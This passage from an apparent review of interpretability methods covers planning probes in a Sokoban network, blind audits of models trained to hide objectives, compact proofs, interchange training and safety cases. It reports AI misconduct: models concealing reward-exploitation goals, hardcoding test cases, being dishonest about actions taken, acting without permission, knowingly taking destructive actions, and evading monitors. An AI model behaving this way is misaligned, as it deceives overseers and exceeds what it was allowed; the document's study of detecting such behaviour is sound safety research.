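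At each square of the board, one linear probe on the network's state predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Forcing the network to stay still for five moves made the predictions more accurate, which suggests that it improves its plan when it has more time.

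To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short route and, at another square, a direction that pointed along the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. They made 25 designs for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, each in eight orientations, which gave 200 levels of each type. They repeated the experiment with five separately trained probes.

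| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In every layer, the trained probes were much better than the random ones at changing the player's route. The random probes' results varied widely, so some arbitrary disturbances of the short route also diverted the player.

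The handmade levels were simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise intervention on hard levels, with a network of the same design. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the move in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when success required at least one of the three alternative directions to work without an obvious deadlock. The probe for the player's own direction predicted future moves fairly well, but interventions with it worked only 7.1 per cent of the time on average.

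In the same study, the researchers trained a probe to predict which target the network would fill next. Of their interventions, changing this predicted target comes closest to swapping an objective, but it had the intended effect in only 4.6 per cent of cases. The probe was not very accurate, so it may have found the wrong direction. The network may also have no separate variable for its next target. In that case, the high-level model with an objective, a situation and action values would be wrong for this network, even though the network plans.

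A later analysis supports that possibility. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels in the network's state stand for moves in particular directions. The network builds its plan in four steps:

1. It activates these channels next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends the paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
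3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it.
4. Where two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels. In 10,000 game positions, changing the channels for box and player movements made the network take the alternative move the researchers had chosen 88.1 per cent of the time.

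*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as the first clear example of an agentic mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. It also reports a difference between the learned values and the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the activity in the plan channels does not record a path's length. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect to the target first. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two paths.

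This is good evidence that causal tests can reveal planning, but the conditions were very favourable. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, its internal state is laid out like the board, and it plans on every level, so no trigger was needed. The researchers knew that the goal was to put boxes on targets, and the difference they found between the network's goal and the training reward is harmless. They also changed the plan by adding directions or setting channel values, whereas an interchange test would have copied states from another game.

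The Sokoban studies also show that a negative finding can be unreliable. In 2024, the researchers reported finding no simultaneous plans and no mechanism for choosing between them, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this way. A year later, an overlapping team showed two competing paths in the same network design and identified the connections through which one suppresses the other. This detailed analysis still left 21 channels unlabeled, and a reviewer would have to find out what they do to establish that the network had no other objective.

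### Swapping goals in robots and language models

Fewer experiments swap a goal directly between runs. *STAGE* (2026) includes a small one with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. For 100 pairs of prompts with different targets, the researchers copied the state at layer 16 from one prompt into the other. If that state carried the target to the part of the model that chooses movements, the robot's action should have shifted towards the action for the copied target.

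It did so in only 37 per cent of cases. The swap moved the original action by 1.135 on the study's scale, but the action's average distance from the one for the new target rose from 1.290 to 1.344. The intervention therefore had a sizeable effect, mostly in the wrong direction. A probe could read the target from the same model's internal state, so the experiment shows again that readable information may not control an action. The researchers call the test preliminary. They tried one layer and one intervention strength, and do not claim that the model ignores the information.

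*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer kind of swap for language models. An attention head compares a query, which determines what it searches for, with keys from other word positions, then collects the values stored there. The researchers copy either the query or the keys and values from another run to steer the model towards a chosen sub-goal and to examine how it selects the next one. In the booking example, these swaps could help separate what the assistant is searching for from the list it searches.

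In both studies, the researchers choose the goals and write them into the prompts, so they can build source runs with a known objective. This is impossible for an objective that nobody suspects.

### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Blind audits come closer to the reviewer's problem. The organisers train a model to have a concealed objective or habit, and investigators try to identify it without being told what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, the organisers trained a language model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams identified the objective.

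Human teams can play such a game only once, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat access, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game from the Marks study in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick too long to an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent.

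Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The researchers instilled the behaviours with example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess.

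The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. The table shows six of the 13 configurations.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
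| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the internal state | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On the models with the stronger training against confession, those tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

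None of the 13 configurations included an interchange test. The closest one added a fixed honesty direction, which doesn't test whether the output changes as a high-level model predicts. An interchange test also needs a candidate algorithm, and the investigator begins without one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, one tool returned internal features related to competitive programming formats. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to find the cheating.

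In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that use internal states helped. Three of those tools read states from 50 general prompts, which probably didn't activate the behaviour. The tool that generates user messages did much better. With its helper model, it led to the right answer in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The target model itself kept generating messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different companies.

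These audits may be easier than real ones. The researchers planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal states, and allowing ten guesses makes a correct one more likely.

An interchange test becomes much more informative once an audit has found a trigger. If an investigator discovers the booking code and the tester puts it in half of the base requests, the IIA of the intended algorithm falls from almost 100 to 62.5 per cent. The tester can then write a second high-level model with variables for the trigger, the cheapest flight and the highest commission, and look for the part of the network whose state switches the assistant from one rule to the other. If the developers remove that part, they should run the triggered requests again, in case a backup takes over.

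## Can proof or training turn a high score into a guarantee?

Tests and audits find a trigger only if someone runs an input that contains it, but a proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Researchers have tried to get from an interpretation of a network to a guarantee either by proving from the weights how well the network performs or by training the network until it matches the intended algorithm.

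### Why proving an abstraction is no easier than proving behaviour

A proof that an algorithm exactly abstracts a network over a set of inputs also proves that the network gives the algorithm's answer on each of them, because the swaps include those where the base and source are the same input, which change nothing. The proof therefore can't be shorter than the shortest proof that the network gives those answers.

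Checking every swap individually takes far more work than checking every answer. If a network has to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Checking the answers takes one run per input, while checking every swap of one variable takes about 281 trillion runs, because each swap uses a pair of inputs.

An explanation can still help, because a proof doesn't have to run the network on each input. Suppose a network multiplies three whole numbers from 0 to 99 by the weights 1.001, 0.999 and 1.002, adds the results, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The total is off by at most

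99 × (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.002) = 0.396.

This error is below 0.5, so rounding always gives the correct sum. The proof uses three weights and covers a million inputs, but only someone who thinks the network adds its inputs would compare those weights with 1.

A less complete explanation gives a weaker guarantee. If we know only that each weight is within 0.002 of 1, the error could be as large as 0.002 times the sum, which is below 0.5 only for sums under 250. The sum is under 250 for 980,400 of the million inputs, so we have proved an accuracy of at least 98.04 per cent. The network may be right on every input because the errors partly cancel, but the proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors.

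### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method. A compact proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's true accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The interpretation guides the design of the program, but the argument doesn't assume that the interpretation is correct. A wrong interpretation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, perhaps 0 per cent, but not false. IIA has no such protection, since a flexible alignment map can reach 100 per cent on an untrained network.

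A compact proof also assumes that unexplained parts of the network take their worst-case values, which is stricter than causal scrubbing, where the results are averaged over random replacements.

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the list 9, 10, 11, 12, the 12 gets about 71 per cent of the total.

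The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also group the much smaller numbers and assume the worst of them | 70.2% | 2 million |
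| The same, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because the attention head averages what it copies. If a model is right on all the simpler lists made from 3, 8, 20 and 11, such as (3, 3, 20, 11) and (8, 8, 20, 11), it must also be right on (3, 8, 20, 11). This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

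The last two rows differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two terms depend on the same number y. When y is 1 they are 0 and 5, and when y is 2 they are 5 and 0, so their sum is always 5. Adding the minimum of each term gives 0, as if y could be 1 and 2 at once. The better strategy moves the part of the second term that depends only on y into the first term before taking minimums, which gives 5 here.

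Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to a guarantee. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the part of the product that reflects a number's size is about 620 times as large as the next largest part, so an explanation based on that part is almost complete. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

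Worst-case errors also compound over any long chain of steps. If each of 100 steps can add 1 per cent to a quantity, the total error could reach 170 per cent, because 1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7. Independent random errors of that size would typically total about 10 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical errors, but those arguments would not rule out a rare failure.

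A proof accounts for every weight, so no hidden branch can change the answer on the inputs that the proof covers. Random tests can't establish this, even with Asiaee's certificates. But a bound of 95.31 per cent leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists unproved, and one of them could be a trigger. The proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to write for "the largest number" but very hard for "honest".

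### What a failed proof reveals

A proof can also show that an explanation is flawed when experiments had seemed to support it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs. The team proposed an explanation of how such networks work that combined two conflicting ones from earlier research.

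Their proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 6 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. Under the explanation, the idealised network has the same lead on every pair, so the second step needs only one run.

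The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as running every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. The researchers inspected those networks and found that many did not fit their explanation.

One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network, although its proposers had run causal interventions with results consistent with it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results were again consistent with it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. Proofs provide weaker evidence against an explanation, because a poor bound may only mean that the proof was too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact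 proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

### From one layer to a small language model

The models of Gross and colleagues had no MLP, the hardest part of a transformer to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied an MLP with 512 neurons in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. It found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. The exact area is known, so a proof only has to bound the difference between it and the total area of the rectangles. It can do this for all inputs at once, using the widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve.

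For the main part of the calculation, the proved limit on the relative error was 48 to 70 per cent, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The explanation was good, but the researchers had no computationally efficient way to prove how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

These proofs also took a lot of human work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a procedure that could construct them automatically. A crosscoder is a trained tool that describes a network's states in many layers as combinations of features from one shared list. The proof passes an error limit from layer to layer:

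error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to 5.12 nine layers later, even before we add the new errors.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got an informative limit for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised that share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the network almost as accurately, so better tools may tighten the limits.

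### Guarantees around chosen inputs

A narrower guarantee can cover small image classifiers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably agree with the whole network near certain images. If C is the circuit and N the whole network, they require

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of a chosen image.

The rest of the network stays fixed, for example at zero, and δ is the largest difference allowed between the outputs. The check feeds the same image to the network and to a copy of the circuit, and a program called α,β-CROWN tries to prove that no image in the region makes their outputs differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

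For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled images. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled search: circuits that agree throughout | Sampled search: time | Proved search: circuits that agree throughout | Proved search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
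| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the tested images but failed on very similar ones.

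Hadad and colleagues also prove a second property, which is closer to the claim that nothing else in the network matters. The components outside the circuit can take any state that some image in the region produces, rather than being fixed at zero, and the circuit must still match the network's output on the chosen images. Only 58 per cent of the handwritten-digit circuits they had found by setting the other components to zero passed this stricter test.

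Both guarantees are about whether part of a network agrees with the whole network, so if the network misreads a 7 as a 1, an accurate circuit will too. A region contains slightly altered versions of a chosen image of a traffic sign, but usually not a new photograph of the same sign, so a branch that responds to a distinctive sticker could go undetected. Current verification programs also can't handle state-of-the-art models.

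### Training the network to match the algorithm

Developers can also change the network instead of proving something about the one they have. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses failed swaps as training examples. In the notation for exact abstraction, it adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = Σ loss(H(b; V ← s), N_θ(b; Z ← s)),

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs. The loss measures how far the network's raw output after the swap is from the algorithm's answer. If L is zero over all pairs, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

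The first AND network, with its IIA of 81.25 per cent, needs only one update. It uses the failed swap from the earlier example, with (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, where the output is −0.05 and should be above zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on this output, which produces the network

h1 = 0.5012p + 0.05q

h2 = 0.05p + 0.5512q

output = 1.0231h1 + 1.0256h2 − 0.9488.

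| Run | Output before | Output after | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.05 | 0.23 | True |
| (True, False) | −0.50 | −0.38 | False |
| (False, True) | −0.45 | −0.33 | False |
| (False, False) | −1.00 | −0.95 | False |
| The swap used for training | −0.05 | 0.13 | True |

The network's four ordinary answers stay the same, and IIA rises to 100 per cent. But the two weights of 0.05 that caused the failures haven't changed, so each hidden unit still depends slightly on the other input, though this no longer affects any answer. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't prove that the hidden units keep the variables separate.

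In deeper networks, each update changes the layers before the swap twice, once for the base run and once for the source run. Geiger and colleagues used the method to train BERT, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the variable in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100 per cent. Ordinary training with extra examples labelled by the same algorithm also produced perfect answers, but IIA stayed very low. Training on swaps had therefore changed how the model computed its answers.

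### Does training on the score weaken it as a test?

If the network passes every possible swap, it doesn't matter how it learned to. But training matters when developers train on some swaps and draw conclusions about others, because the network is then likely to pass the swaps it was trained on even if it hasn't learned a general rule.

The invented reviewer from earlier starts with a 50 per cent chance that a network follows a rule everywhere, a 45 per cent chance that it has memorised answers, and a 5 per cent chance that it has a trigger. When a memorising network passed only one time in ten, a pass raised the chance that the network follows the rule everywhere to 84 per cent. If training on the test swaps lets a memorising network pass nine times in ten, a pass raises that chance only to 52 per cent. Training may also make a general rule more likely to begin with, but that needs separate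 evidence.

An experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. The input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determined which of the other three the network should report. Certain digits never appeared in certain corners during training, such as 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but they did appear there in the test images.

| Training method | Correct on new images | IIA on training images | IIA on new images |
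|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Swaps within the same corner | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between corners | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by copying digits between corners | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Training on swaps within the same corner gave the highest IIA on the training images, 99.5 per cent, and the lowest on new ones. A reviewer who saw only the training score would have approved a network that failed on almost every new image. Swaps between corners solved most of the problem, probably in part because they put digits into corners where those digits never appeared in the training images. Copying digits in the images themselves worked almost as well.

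Held-out swaps are therefore essential, and they should differ from the training swaps in the ways that matter when the network is used. New pairs of familiar inputs would not have exposed this failure. Developers could also hold out a type of intervention. For example, they could train on swaps of one variable, then test on swaps of two variables at once or swaps of network parts outside the alignment map.

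Even good results on these tests wouldn't rule out a dormant trigger. If no training run activates the payment system's secret branch, the branch's weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent on this loss leaves them unchanged. The trained system would then match the authorisation algorithm on every swap used in training and still approve the secret phrase.

### Later uses

Researchers have since applied the training objective to other problems. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to build medical knowledge into a network that predicts glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to train a second model to mirror the internal steps of a classifier that combines several types of data, in order to explain that classifier.

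Some recent work on language models trains the intervention and leaves the network unchanged. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a reversible non-linear map on pairs of prompts, one with a chosen feature and one without. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) learns interventions that perform about as well as DAS given the same data and training budget. Such methods can help find or control a feature, but they don't make the network follow an intended algorithm.

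Training a network to follow an algorithm requires specifying the algorithm first. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in interchange intervention training the researcher supplies the high-level model. Researchers can do this for a task like pointing at digits, but for honesty, developers would again need to know the right answer after every swap.

### What each route guarantees

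| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Largest model in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof of accuracy | A minimum share of correct answers | All possible inputs to a small task | One layer |
| Compact proof from a crosscoder | A limit on error in one MLP layer, but nothing useful for the whole model | A chosen dataset | 33 million parameters |
| Provable circuit discovery | The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | All images close to chosen ones | Small image classifiers |
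| Interchange intervention training | Exact abstraction, if the loss is zero | The pairs over which the loss is zero | BERT, with 12 layers |

Training has been applied to larger models than proof has, but its guarantee holds only if the loss reaches zero, which Geiger and colleagues don't expect in practice. Even then, zero loss on a sample of pairs establishes nothing about other pairs. Proofs hold for every input they cover, but the useful ones cover only very small networks or small input regions.

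Developers could combine the two, first training a network to follow an algorithm and then proving that it does. For example, in the updated AND network, h1 is at least 0.5012 whenever p is True, and h2 is at least 0.5512 whenever q is True. If both variables are True after a swap, the output is therefore at least 0.13, and if either is False, the output is at most −0.28. These two limits replace all 32 interchange tests. For the original network, the first limit would have been −0.05, so the proof would correctly have failed.

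Training could shrink the unexplained parts of a language model, but a proof would still have to bound their combined effect through every layer. The crosscoder study could not bound this effect for a model with 33 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the size of Alpaca.

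## What weight can such evidence bear in a decision to deploy a model?

No useful proof yet covers a whole language model, so anyone deciding whether to deploy one has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. Safety-critical industries have long done this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a payment system might be acceptably safe for domestic purchases under $500 but not for international transfers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable AI systems, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

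### Where an interchange result fits

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) discusses four kinds of argument that a system is safe to deploy. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An interchange result mainly supports the argument that the system is trustworthy.

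If the developers of the payment system claimed that it is acceptably safe for domestic purchases under $500, they would need to support several narrower claims.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What interchange tests add |
|---|---|---|
| It decides correctly on typical requests | Accuracy on a fresh sample | Nothing |
| It decides by checking authorisation | Interchange tests on held-out requests | Most of the evidence |
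| It will do the same on new kinds of request | Separate tests for each language and type of request | Evidence about the kinds tested |
| Nothing else in it can cause an approval | Audits and deliberate attacks | Little, because a dormant branch passes |
| A mistake would cause limited damage | Spending caps, monitoring and reversible payments | Nothing |

A reviewer can check how much the case for deployment depends on the interchange result by removing it and seeing whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. If accuracy and spending caps are enough on their own, the result is useful extra support. But if the developers argue that the system will handle untested requests correctly because it uses the right mechanism, they need both the interchange result and separate evidence that the mechanism keeps working on new inputs.

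### What to report with the score

The table shows what a usable report of an IIA of 98 per cent might contain, with invented details.

| Item | Example for the payment system |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "Authorised or not" determines approval. The developers also tested the rival "registered device or not". |
| Alignment map | One linear direction in layer 18. The same type of map scores 52% on an untrained copy. |
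| Input distribution | Domestic requests in English from March, including those the system got wrong. |
| Intervention distribution | One variable copied from a new source. In half of the pairs, the answer should change. |
| Sample size | 3,000 independent pairs, of which 2,940 agreed. The 95% interval runs from 97.4% to 98.5%. |
| Known failures | 41 of the 60 failures involved joint accounts. |
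| Not examined | Other layers, foreign payments and later versions of the model. |

The last row matters most when the finding is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70 per cent. The review recommends stating the limits of the search in the claim itself. A team that checked only the 10 per cent of components with the highest importance scores should report that it found no such circuit among those components, not that none exists.

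They also recommend comparing results with simple baselines and reporting failures as well as successes. One of their measures, specificity, covers something that IIA leaves out, which is whether an intervention also changes unrelated behaviour:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours.

The formula uses the size of each effect and ignores its direction. If replacing the "authorised" state changes the approval score by 4 units and the choice of currency by 1, specificity is 4/5, or 0.8. A low value would suggest that the state carries much more than authorisation. The result depends on which control behaviours the developers choose, so they should list them. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that pass marks for such measures may have little theoretical basis and need calibrating against experience.

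Outside reviewers also need enough access to repeat the tests, because they can't verify an IIA that only the developer can measure. The same criticism has been made of a different measure. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text, as a step towards a common measure of AI progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

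### What developers rely on now

OpenAI has started to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first of a proposed series of capability limits to focus on monitorability.

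OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The practices it lists include cleaning training data, tracking whether models recognise tests, keeping tamper-proof records and monitoring agents as they act, none of which is an interchange test.

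Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors a model with classifiers that inspect its internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like any probe, these classifiers provide no causal evidence, but that matters less here because they are used only to choose what to investigate, not to certify the model as safe.

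OpenAI's most prominent recent decision against a release, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, was based on the model's behaviour. In tests, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Anthropic reports more evidence from inside its models. The system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 describes using several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. One of them, the attribution graph, traces how internal features influence each other and the output. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that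 these actions are transgressive. Here the internal evidence revealed a problem rather than a reason to trust the model.

AllThings.How reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than in earlier models. This is causal evidence that the representations affect behaviour, but it isn't an interchange test, because the researchers suppressed the representations instead of copying them from another run. Anthropic said the finding needed further work, and released the model before fully resolving it.

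None of these published uses makes a release depend on an interchange test or a minimum IIA, but such tests could strengthen some of them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant. One reason is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An interchange test whose expected answers come from a written algorithm avoids that problem.

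Interchange tests could also check attribution graphs. Researchers often build these graphs from a simpler replacement network that approximates the original model. If the replacement reaches the same answers through a different computation, the graph doesn't describe how the original works. Barez and colleagues suggest treating the replacement as the high-level model and its features as the variables, then using interchange interventions to compare it with the original. This test wouldn't require anyone to write an algorithm for honesty. But even a perfect match would not show that the people reading the graph had recognised every dangerous feature.

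### The dispute over interpretability

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and uses interventions to establish cause and effect. They describe interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as two popular ways to do this. By that standard, a successful probe is not enough to support a developer's claim that the payment system bases its decisions on authorisation.

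Some researchers hope that understanding a model's internals will eventually support much stronger conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour. The review calls the most demanding programme "ambitious interpretability". Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, so researchers need a complete account to rule out hidden failures. Leo Gao, one of its proponents, acknowledges that current tools fall far short of this. He proposes starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

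In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research, on interpretability or any other approach, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. According to a reader's comment on the post that summarises part of his reasoning, current methods are noisy, and a model could evade them by hiding its intentions in more complex representations. Nanda still considers interpretability worth investing in as one of several safeguards. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, but doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

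Nanda has since moved further from the ambitious programme. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now prefers tasks on which researchers can measure success with today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple change to the model's internal state worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

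According to Barez and colleagues, some researchers now try to build models that are easier to understand, instead of relying entirely on analyzing models after training. It is unclear whether this will lead to complete understanding.

The review supports parts of both positions. According to the review, mechanistic analysis is most necessary for verifying that a model lacks a capability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. But it also concludes that mechanistic interpretability should be one component of a layered defence, not a guarantee on its own. Both can be true because a method can be necessary for a task before it is able to do it. The causal standard concerns what counts as evidence for a mechanism, while Nanda's argument concerns how reliable that evidence can become. A reviewer can therefore require a causal test for every claim about a model's internals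 without making the release depend on such a test.

Other objections concern what happens after a test. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers question the reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". In another comment on Nanda's post, a reader doubts that non-behavioural evidence would convince other people that a model is deceptive. This doubt applies somewhat less to an interchange test than to a probe, because the test visibly changes the model's output. But managers under pressure to launch could dismiss that change because it comes from an artificial intervention.

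### The costs of a wrong pass and a wrong alarm

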